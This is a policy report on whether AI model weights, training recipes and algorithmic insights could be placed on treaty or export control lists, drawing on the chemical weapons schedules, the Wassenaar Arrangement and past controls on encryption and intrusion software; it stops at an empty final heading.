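# Putting AI model weights and training methods on treaty control lists

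## What does a treaty list do, and why are model weights a difficult item for one?

Many arms control treaties have an annex listing the items that the parties must ban, limit, declare or open to inspection. Inspectors use this list when they visit a site. The items are usually physical, such as missiles, machines and drums of chemicals. Researchers who propose international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow from these treaties, but this is difficult because much of what makes an AI system capable is information. The central item is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Together with the architecture, the design that fixes how the numbers combine, the weights make up the whole working model, and a developer stores them as a file. Could states put such a file on a treaty list, and could anyone check what they declared about it? The chemical weapons treaty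 is a useful example of what that would take because it has one of the most detailed lists in force.

### The chemical schedules

States signed the *Chemical Weapons Convention* in Paris in January 1993, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers it. Each party promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it has. A toxic chemical or a precursor (an ingredient that reacts to form one) counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Because the definition depends on purpose, a state that made a weapon from an unlisted chemical would still break the treaty.

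So the lists serve a different purpose from the ban. They identify the chemicals that parties must report and let inspectors check. There are three lists, called "schedules", with 47 numbered entries between them, and the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* warns that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 covers known weapons, such as sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin, along with their close chemical relatives and the ingredients used in the last step of making them. Most of these chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies once used as weapons and factories now make in bulk.

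The duties that follow from a listing get lighter from one schedule to the next, and nearly all of them depend on weight.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on holdings | 1 tonne per state, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective use only | None | None |
| A site must declare above | 100 g a year | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes a year |
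| Inspectors visit above | Every declared facility | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows inspectors up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant, for example. They compare the declared figures for production, processing and consumption with the plant's records, look for signs that someone has diverted the chemical, and take samples to check for undeclared listed chemicals. A state must also report sites that synthesise more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals. Any party can request a challenge inspection of any location on another party's territory, including a plant that makes only unlisted chemicals.

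The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules do not list synthesis routes. Its definition of a toxic chemical applies regardless of the "method of production", and methods appear only as an entry in the annual declaration that a Schedule 1 facility files. The convention also requires parties to avoid hampering the exchange of scientific and technical information for permitted purposes when they apply its rules. A chemist who gave a recipe to a weapons programme could probably still violate the ban on assisting anyone "in any way", but merely owning the recipe would not be an offence. The drafters could leave recipes off the schedules because a recipe for sarin harms nobody until someone buys the precursors and runs a plant, both of which leave traces.

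### Lists for transfer and lists for possession

An export control list is narrower than a treaty list. It names items that need a licence to leave a country or reach a foreign person, and one government can run it alone. Officials review an item when someone proposes to transfer it, so the list doesn't cover what a company makes and keeps at home.

A treaty list can govern production and possession as well as trade. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each party to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, even if they never cross a border. It also restricts transfers: a party may send these chemicals only to another party, for the same few permitted purposes, normally with 30 days' notice to the OPCW, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third state. The cap is much harder to verify than the transfer rules, because a state can enforce export licences by policing its own exporters, but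 to trust a cap it needs some assurance about what its rivals keep in their own buildings.

Even the transfer rules are built around physical shipments. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reproduces a 2008 decision in which the convention's parties agreed that, for certain declarations, "import" means a physical movement. They wanted to reduce mismatches between exporters' and importers' figures. Comparing those figures works because each shipment should appear in both countries' records. A download involves no shipment for a customs officer to weigh. Export lawyers call it an intangible transfer, a term that also covers passing on controlled software or technology by email, remote access, speech or training.

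### Weights, recipes and insights

A negotiator who wanted to list "advanced AI" could choose from several kinds of information, of which model weights are the most concrete. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, so a single training run can produce many of them, and the later ones are nearly as capable as the finished model. Developers of closed-weight models keep the final weights private and usually sell access over the internet, while developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download.

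Developers produce a model's weights with a training recipe, which consists of the data mixture, code, settings and procedures used for that particular model. The recipe draws on algorithmic insights, which are general ideas that make training or running models cheaper or better and that can be explained in a paper or a conversation. One example is the transformer, the architecture that most current language models use. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

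*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND that drew on 20 experts, puts recipes and ideas under one heading. This makes sense for a security officer, because the same recipe may exist as code, as a document and as knowledge in its developers' heads, and a thief can go after any of these. The differences matter more to someone drawing up a treaty list.

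Insights are the easiest to copy. A few lines of pseudocode can be enough, and participants in the RAND workshop thought that something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or talk at a party. A full recipe is longer, and a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Weights take up even more space, though a fast connection can transfer them quickly. A researcher can reproduce a whole insight from memory, and a good engineer can reproduce a fair part of a recipe, but reciting a trillion weights at one per second would take more than 31,000 years.

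Weights, recipes and insights also differ in how easily others can rediscover them. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, some innovations give their owner an advantage for only weeks, partly because others find them independently. A rival with enough time and computing power can probably work out a recipe that does as well. Another laboratory can also train a model of similar ability, but it will not arrive at the same weights. On all of these counts, weights are the best candidate for a list, recipes are a poor one, and insights are the worst.

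The order is different for strategic value. Whoever obtains a frontier model's weights can run the model at once, given the hardware, while an insight is of little use without computing power, data and engineers. But an insight can improve many later models. The RAND study gives the example of an adversary who had learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. The adversary would have gained no model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. The study also cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls to an eighth in two years. A treaty that listed weights but not insights would therefore govern existing models while the computing power needed to make equivalent ones kept falling.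 The two categories also overlap, since a thief who takes the weights may learn some of the methods from them.

### Copying a trillion parameters

Chemical lists work because a chemical has a fixed identity, inspectors can weigh it, everything that enters a plant must either leave in some form or remain there, and the plant has a fixed location. A simple calculation shows how much of this applies to a file of model weights.

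Take a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each of which its developer stores in 8 bits. The file is 8 trillion bits, or about 1 terabyte. A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second, so the copy takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

a little over 13 minutes at full speed. These are realistic sizes. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to 1.56 terabytes when the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted its release, and the same link would move it in about 21 minutes. At the end the sender still has everything it had at the start. If every holder then passes the one-terabyte file on at the same speed, there are eight complete copies after 40 minutes. Eight people who share out a tonne of sarin get 125 kilograms each.

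Quantity thresholds don't work well for model weights. The Chemical Weapons Convention can leave a laboratory alone below 100 grams because a small amount of a chemical does less harm than a large amount. Half a weight file is close to useless, but anyone with a whole file can copy it to every computer they own. File size is also a poor measure of danger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter; at 16 bits each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes. A limit in terabytes would therefore mostly reward compression. This is one reason several rules instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26. However, training compute doesn't measure how many copies of the model exist.

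The convention also treats quantity as evidence of purpose. A hospital pharmacy with a few grams of a nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical that doctors have used against cancer, has an obvious explanation, but a warehouse with five tonnes of it does not. Controls on model weights would lose this evidence, and that loss is easier to overlook. A company that wants a model to answer customers' letters and a group that wants it to plan cyberattacks might hold the same terabyte of weights.

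Material balance fares worst of all. A Schedule 1 facility reports what it produced, consumed, received, shipped and had in store at the end of the year, along with the listed precursors it used. Put together, the figures have to add up:

closing stock = opening stock + produced + received − consumed − shipped.

Suppose a facility starts the year with 20 kilograms, makes 50, uses 45 in research and ships 10. It should have 15 left. If inspectors find 12, they can ask about the missing 3 kilograms and check the precursor figures for an explanation. Plants lose some material and measurements have errors, so the totals never match exactly, but a large diversion should show up as a shortfall. This check doesn't work for model weights because copying a file leaves the original in place. If a developer declares one copy, inspectors will find one copy whether the developer has sent out none or a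 thousand.

Model weights have only part of the fixed identity that makes a chemical easy to list. Sarin is the same molecule in every country, with the same registry number, 107-44-8. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, identifies one exact weight file very reliably. But changing a single bit gives the file a new hash and usually leaves the model behaving as before. A developer can also make a derivative model by fine-tuning, compressing, merging or pruning the weights. Chemists solved a similar problem rather well by listing families of molecules. The first entry in Schedule 1 covers a family of sarin-like molecules that differ in their side chains, so a small change to the molecule does not take it off the list. The schedules have only 47 entries, but the 2024 *Handbook on Chemicals* has 2,236 scheduled chemicals, according to India's national authority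 for the convention (NACWC). Family entries are useful because molecules with similar structures tend to have similar effects, whereas nobody can yet tell what a model can do by looking at the numbers in its weight file.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that people can copy weights without the physical constraints that apply to fissile material, but it also cites earlier RAND work for the view that terabyte-sized files may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect. This helps a company guarding its own network against thieves. It helps a treaty inspector much less, because a government that wants to hide a copy controls the network on which the copying happens.

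Model weights are also hard to locate. A drive small enough for a coat pocket can hold the trillion-parameter file, and published weights spread at once. On the day Willison wrote about Kimi K3, seven companies were already offering it through a single marketplace. But running a model of that size for many users takes a great many specialised chips, which need buildings and electricity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which models its AI oversight body on the OPCW, proposes a global registry of computing hardware, quotas on chip production and compulsory declarations of data centres, all of which concern things that an inspector can count or visit.

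## How does the Wassenaar Arrangement control technology that has no physical form?

Governments already control exports of some kinds of information, and many of them work from two lists kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement. This group of 42 exporting states coordinates controls on conventional arms and on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members include the United States, Japan, India, Russia and nearly all European Union (EU) countries, but not China. The group grew out of COCOM, a Cold War committee whose 17 members coordinated export controls along East-West lines until they disbanded it in March 1994. States agreed to set up the Arrangement in December 1995 in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague.

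The Arrangement is not a treaty. The WTO describes its decisions as politically binding, so a state that ignored one would break a promise to its partners but not international law. Governments put the lists into effect through their own legislation. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, each state alone decides whether to allow or refuse a given transfer. The Arrangement has a small secretariat in Vienna, where members normally hold a plenary once a year, and it has no inspectors. For destinations outside the group, members report their arms transfers and some dual-use transfers and refusals every six months.

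### How a list of objects reaches information

The Munitions List has 22 main entries for military items, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The Dual-Use List has nine categories, from special materials to aerospace, with separate entries for software and technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) contains the definitions that determine how much these entries cover. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) repeats the general notes on software and technology almost word for word and makes them binding law in every EU country.

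The Arrangement defines "technology" as "specific information necessary for the 'development', 'production' or 'use' of a product". It can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, tables and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training, consulting and working knowledge. An engineer who explains a process over the phone may therefore be exporting technology, just like one who emails the drawings. Development runs from design research to prototypes and pilot production, production includes testing and quality assurance, and use includes repair.

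On its own, this definition would cover much of what an arms maker's staff know. The General Technology Note, which applies across the Dual-Use List, narrows it to technology "required" for a listed item. Required technology is only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

An entry on composite materials illustrates the test. It covers certain structures with a metal or carbon matrix if their carbon fibres exceed a specific modulus (stiffness relative to weight) of 10.15 million metres and a specific tensile strength of 177,000 metres. In a 300-page manual on making such structures, most pages might describe steps that every manufacturer uses, and those pages would need no licence. A page on the heat treatment that lifts the fibres over both thresholds probably would need one, even if the customer only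 wanted to make bicycle frames, because required technology stays under control "even when applicable to any uncontrolled item".

The Arrangement applies a different test to software, which it defines as a collection of programs. A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that is convertible into that form. Some entries describe a piece of software directly, while others cover any software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. The Munitions List also covers software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment.

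Members then exclude several kinds of information. The most important exclusion covers anything "in the public domain", which they define as technology or software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a journal article can qualify even if readers may not reprint it. Another exclusion covers "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". An inventor may disclose the minimum information necessary for a patent application. An exporter may also send the minimum that a customer needs to install, operate and repair an item that is uncontrolled or already licensed. The General Software Note exempts software that anyone can buy from retail stock and install without much help, but this exemption does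 not apply to the encryption entries.

Catch-all controls apply to items that are not on a control list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) includes a 2003 understanding on exports of such items to destinations under an arms embargo. Members agreed to require authorisation if officials tell the exporter that the items may be for a military end-use, meaning use with something on that member's military list. An exporter who knows of a military end-use must notify the authorities. In a 2026 analysis of export controls on AI, Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that catch-all controls also apply to items destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems. Governments can use these controls to stop exports that the drafters of the lists did not foresee, but only if someone knows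 what the buyer intends.

### An algorithm, a dataset and a trained model

Neither list has an entry specifically for AI models, so an exporter has to determine whether an algorithm, a dataset or a model counts as software or technology for some other item on the lists. Brockmann finds that the answer is often open to interpretation and that many states are unsure how to apply the rules.

A firm might train a guided missile's recognition system with a general algorithm, such as a standard method for adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors. The missile is on the Munitions List, and the algorithm is useful for developing it. But the same algorithm also trains translation software and spam filters, so it is hard to call it "peculiarly responsible" for anything the missile does. Brockmann concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms would in most cases fail the "required" test,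 even if the finished model were controlled. However, the definition allows different products to share the same required technology, so a general method could still need a licence if it were specifically what carried a listed item past its threshold.

Many basic algorithms are also in the public domain, because researchers publish them and share the code. The current rules mostly don't cover secret algorithmic insights either. If a laboratory found a much cheaper way to train language models and kept it secret, the public-domain exclusion would not apply, and the basic-research exclusion probably wouldn't either, because the work had a practical aim. Yet the laboratory would usually need no licence to send the method abroad, because cheaper training of language models is not a controlled characteristic of any listed item.

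A curated military dataset is much easier to control. Raw images of vehicles have many uses, but Brockmann observes that selecting, cleaning and labelling them for training often makes their intended purpose easier to see. If a contractor collects infrared images of armoured vehicles, labels each one by type and uses them to train a missile's seeker, the collection could count as technical data required for developing the missile. It might also fall under a Munitions List entry for "libraries", or collections of technical information, specially designed or modified for military use with listed systems. Many arms producers label their own data or commission a private dataset, which makes classification easier.

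Trained models are harder to classify, partly because weights are numbers and a program is a sequence of instructions. A weight file on its own does not obviously meet the definition of software, although a package that includes the code for running the model does. Weights could instead be treated as technical data, the examples of which include "models, formulae, tables". The drafters were presumably thinking of engineering models, but Brockmann considers it conceivable that the term also covers trained AI models. The classification can affect whether weights are controlled, because software must usually be specially designed or modified for a listed item, while technology must be required for one.

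The contractor's finished recognition model would probably meet either test. The entry on software that gives unlisted equipment military functions might cover a model fine-tuned so that a commercial drone could pick out artillery. A general-purpose language model would normally meet neither test, even if an army bought it to help plan operations, because its developer did not design it for any listed item. States may disagree about cases that fall between these, since some interpret "specially designed" more strictly than others.

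Controls therefore weaken as a model becomes more general. A narrow target-recognition model may need a licence, while a frontier model that could help with weapons design, cyberattacks and many other tasks may not. Proposals for AI treaties mostly concern frontier models. Brockmann recognises that off-the-shelf models may end up in sensitive military systems, but argues that controlling every widely applicable model and dataset would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Catch-all controls can cover a general model when its destination or end-use triggers them, but a developer that sends weights to a data centre abroad may know little about who will eventually use the model there.

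### Policing transfers that leave no shipment

Exporters almost always send algorithms, training data and models as intangible transfers. Wassenaar members agree in a statement attached to the control lists that national law should permit controls "irrespective of the way in which the transfer takes place". At a minimum, this covers physical shipments and transmission by electronic media, fax or telephone. The statement concerns exports between countries, so the agreed minimum doesn't cover briefing a foreign engineer who is already inside the exporting country. A government can still control such briefings under its own law.

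For physical goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement's enforcement guidance recommends that officials examine goods and documents at the point of export, detain suspect shipments and, where necessary, confirm that the goods arrived. A file sent over the internet passes through no such checkpoint, so the Arrangement's non-binding 2006 guidance on intangible transfers relies heavily on exporters. It recommends that governments define in law what counts as an intangible export and when one occurs, identify the companies, universities and individuals that hold controlled technology, and explain the rules to them. It also recommends that exporters keep records of what they transferred, when and to whom, and that officials be able to inspect those records. The guidance also supports regular compliance checks, training for investigators, monitoring of suspects and penalties for violations.

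Companies do much of this work through an internal compliance programme. Under guidelines that members adopted in 2011 and updated in 2025, a senior manager serves as chief export control officer. Staff check whether an item is on a control list, screen the customer and the stated end-use, and confirm before the transfer that the item matches its licence. They also archive export documents, which may include records of electronic transfers. The 2011 text recommends that people outside the sales department review the system, perhaps once a year. If the officer confirms a violation, the company should report it promptly to the authorities. An AI developer's officer would need to know who can copy the weights and where the copies go. Brockmann likewise says that exporters cannot comply without properly managing their data and access to it.

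Brockmann says that to detect and prove violations, authorities have to rely on procedures such as specialised audits that use digital forensics. At an AI company, investigators might search server logs, email archives and storage devices for traces of a transfer. This can work well when they already suspect a particular company and know which file to look for, but they are much less likely to discover a transfer that nobody suspects.

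The record-keeping advice has a related weakness, because it covers only licensed transfers. A company that wrongly decides its model is not on a list never applies for a licence, so it may never create the record an inspector would want. According to Brockmann, some companies and researchers may not even realise that they are exporters. A dishonest employee can avoid the company's systems by carrying the weights out on a private drive. Even with a licensed export, an official who confirms that the file reached the right customer learns nothing about any copies the customer made afterwards.

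All of these methods also work only if the government wants to catch the exporter. If a government secretly sent a model's weights to an ally, or helped a company do so, its auditors would have no reason to investigate. Other members could complain or refuse to share technology in future, but the Arrangement gives them no right to examine the company's servers.

### New list entries and the consensus rule

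Neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the EU appears to have adopted a list entry for AI models in 2025 or 2026. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, but none on AI models. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

In at least one public proposal, Brockmann suggested that Wassenaar members or the EU could add entries for specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition systems. Each entry's software and technology controls could include technical parameters, which would help exporters classify the related data and models. This would be a modest change, because each control would still be based on a particular system and would not cover general-purpose models. Governments may have discussed something broader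 in private, but Wassenaar members keep their deliberations confidential, so a proposal could fail without any public record.

A proposal needs consensus to succeed, and according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a Russian veto blocked several other additions to the lists. In response, the EU and a growing number of states adopted controls on items that members had proposed and discussed in the group. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls, reported that the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" coalition without Russia. It cited an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that criticised the need for unanimity and the single annual plenary.

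The EU has gone furthest in adding to the Arrangement's controls without a new consensus. In May 2025, its member states told the European Commission that they had all committed to controlling additional items, and the Commission added these to the EU list that November. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, they were the first items on the list that the multilateral regimes had not agreed on. They have their own "500" series of entry numbers. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported another update in September 2026. The additions included equipment for developing and inspecting the masks used in advanced chipmaking, single-wafer cleaning equipment and some advanced computing circuits.

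These examples are all hardware, and recent US policy has also focused on chips. The United States added some closed model weights to its national list in 2025 but never enforced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and added restrictions on advanced chips and remote access to them.

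The same month, officials from the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Four of them (Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) are outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Russia is not a signatory. A like-minded group such as this could in principle agree on a common list of AI items without facing Russia's veto, though signing a declaration commits a government to much less than agreeing on what needs a licence.

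Even without Russia's veto, model weights would fit poorly with the Wassenaar Arrangement's criteria for new dual-use entries. An item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities, and it can plausibly be argued that the most capable models are. Members should also consider whether the item is available outside the group, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already controls it. These are factors to consider rather than strict conditions, but model weights do badly on several of them. Exports of weights are hard to police, and governments have no agreed way to measure which models are dangerous enough to list. Availability outside the group is also a serious problem, since China is not a member and Moonshot AI has already published Kimi K3 there.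 Requiring export licences for a model of similar ability would achieve little while foreign buyers could download Kimi K3 instead, so an entry would make most sense for models well ahead of anything companies outside the group have released.

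## What happened when governments listed cryptography and intrusion software?

The nearest precedents for listing model weights are the controls on encryption and intrusion software. The United States treated encryption software as a munition until 1996, and the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for "intrusion software", such as spyware, to its dual-use list in 2013. Anyone can copy either kind of code, and both have many legitimate users. In both cases, governments began with a broad control, researchers and companies objected, and officials narrowed it years later.

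### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department licensed exports of encryption software under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules for weapons. A department official, quoted in the federal appeals court decision *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999), explained that if good encryption spread, foreign intelligence targets could more easily hide their communications from the United States.

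President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department in December 1996, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) added it to the national list of dual-use items. The move did not relax the rules much. The department exempted most software if it was publicly available, resulted from fundamental research or was already offered by foreign suppliers, but it did not extend these exemptions to encryption software. Posting encryption code on a website counted as an export unless the author took precautions against downloads from abroad. Officials judged each licence application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline.

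Officials measured the strength of an encryption product mainly by the length of its key in bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all. A home computer in 2004 could test about a million keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes

2⁴⁰ ÷ 10⁶ ≈ 1.1 million seconds,

or just under 13 days. A 56-bit key would take the same computer about 2,300 years, and a 64-bit key about 585,000 years. Specialised machines were much faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key within days on a machine that cost about $250,000.

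For much of the 1990s, the practical limit for ordinary exports was a 40-bit key, so browser makers shipped a weak version abroad and a strong one at home. The limit rose as computers improved. For a time, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, which lets authorities obtain users' keys. Wassenaar members later removed controls on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) adopted that limit in the United States. Companies could upgrade 40-bit and 56-bit mass-market products to 64 bits once a corporate official certified in a letter that only the key length had changed.

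Whether code was controlled also depended on the medium. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) spread over the internet after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for several years without bringing charges. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. The 1996 rules exempted printed source code but covered the same text on a floppy disk or CD-ROM. Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into a working program.

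### Bernstein, Junger and the question of speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled less than four printed pages. He had noticed that the regulations controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, whose output nobody can feasibly reverse. Snuffle showed how to build a cipher around any such function, and Bernstein left the function out of the code. The State Department told him that he could not export the program, a paper describing the method or a set of instructions in English without a licence. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department dropped its claim that the paper needed one.

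In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing scheme was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that an author needed the government's permission before publishing. It was unconstitutional because it gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and did not provide for review by a court. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a computer directly, but the majority answered that a text can have a function and still be protected. Judge Nelson, in dissent, thought that most people export encryption code for what it does and only a few to discuss it.

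The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Weights are closer to object code than to anything a person would read, so even this ruling would leave their status open.

The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government loosened the regulations before the rehearing, and the judges sent the case back to the trial court. Bernstein continued his challenge against the new rules. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them, for instance against researchers who changed an algorithm while working together at a conference. The trial judge relied on those promises and dismissed the case in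 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) said he would return to court if officials "change their mind and start harassing Internet-security researchers."

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials decided that four of the five programs he submitted needed a licence. They let him export a printed chapter of his textbook, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled code. A trial court ruled against him, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. But they added that national security can outweigh this protection, and that courts should consider what the code does when weighing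 the government's interest. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way".

The Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new regulations, and Junger gave up the suit. Junger (2001) explained on a mailing list that he had won on appeal and now faced "an unhappy District Court Judge". The appeals court's ruling that source code is protected speech stood, but neither lawsuit settled whether the government could require a licence to publish it.

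### The 2000 rules and the notice requirement

The January 2000 rules let companies export encryption products of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers, usually after a technical review. Companies could also export widely sold retail products to governments. Other exports to governments still needed a licence, and restrictions remained on seven countries that the United States regarded as supporters of terrorism. In June 2002 the same Commerce Department agency, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), let companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most destinations without a licence after a 30-day review.

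The January 2000 rules treated published source code much more lightly, partly because officials wanted to accommodate open-source development. An author who charged no licence fee or royalty for commercial products built with the code could post it without a review. The author only had to email the agency the web address, or a copy of the code, by the time the code went online. This notice covered the initial export, and people who later used the code did not have to send their own. Authors did not have to screen downloads, and posting code where anyone could download it did not by itself count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden destination.

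This notice requirement gave officials a register of published code but no chance to stop publication. A similar requirement for open-weight models would place little burden on developers and would let a government see which models were in circulation, but it would not limit who obtained them.

### The intrusion-software entry

The 2013 Wassenaar entry on intrusion software targeted surveillance products commonly called spyware or "state trojans", according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*. Wassenaar members defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that it runs instructions from outside.

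Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement controlled systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology required to develop intrusion software. They did not control intrusion software itself, so a traveller who took an infected phone abroad would not be treated as exporting spyware. But the technology control covered the knowledge used to create attacks, which defenders also need.

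The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) set out how the United States would apply the entry. The agency proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada. The controls would cover proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, as well as products for penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its network and find weaknesses. Officials would normally refuse licences for tools that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed.

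Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's server software. To show that the flaw is serious, she writes a short program that takes over a test server, then sends the company an explanation of how the program works. A criminal could use the same explanation to build an attack. Under the 2015 draft, she might have needed a licence to send the explanation privately, even though the company needed it to protect its customers.

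The agency received almost 300 comments. Many objected that the entry was too broad and technically inaccurate, that it would burden legitimate transactions with licensing, and that the technology control could cripple security research. Officials decided amending the US draft would not be enough, so they went back to the other Wassenaar members. A first attempt failed in 2016, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware US Finally Enacts Intrusion Software Rule*, but the members agreed to changes in December 2017.

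The new text used the phrase "command and control" to describe the listed hardware and software more precisely. It excluded products that only deliver basic software updates. Most importantly for the Boston researcher, it exempted technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to a cyber incident.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) applied the revised entry in the United States. It took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. A new licence exception allows exports of the listed tools to most destinations. Exporters generally still need a licence to supply governments in a long list of countries that raise security concerns, and private customers in a shorter list. The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without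 its owner's permission. The usual exclusion for published software and technology still applies.

One company still feared it would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before talking to them. In the final version in the Federal Register (2022), the government's official journal, the agency agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement. Other commenters wanted broader exemptions for sharing information that could prevent future attacks. The agency replied that much of this sharing did not need a licence and promised to clarify its guidance.

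### How well did the controls work?

People around the world obtained the encryption program PGP despite the export controls, and researchers had published much of the underlying mathematics. But foreign customers got browsers with weak 40-bit keys, although the United States allowed stronger encryption for banking and later for online merchants, insurers and health organisations. In 2015, after those rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still supported export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick some browsers into using it. The Ninth Circuit cited evidence that the controls also led some people in the field to censor themselves for fear of hurting future licence applications.

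Defenders can reply that the controls aimed to slow the spread of strong encryption, and the export browsers are good evidence that they did. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so the controls probably kept strong encryption from many foreign customers for several years. But the official who explained the policy had warned about foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers, who had the most reason to look for something better, so the delay probably affected ordinary customers more. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the intelligence gained justified that burden, because the agencies keep their results secret.

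The case for the intrusion-software entry is stronger now than it was in 2015. The 2021 rule drew only 12 comments, a crude measure, but one that suggests the rewording had resolved many of the objections. Officials can refuse to license a spyware sale to a repressive government, while most defensive work continues without a licence. It does not follow that governments now buy less spyware. A customer turned away by a US company may find a supplier elsewhere, and the exemption for published software means that freely available hacking tools are not controlled.

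### Lessons for model weights

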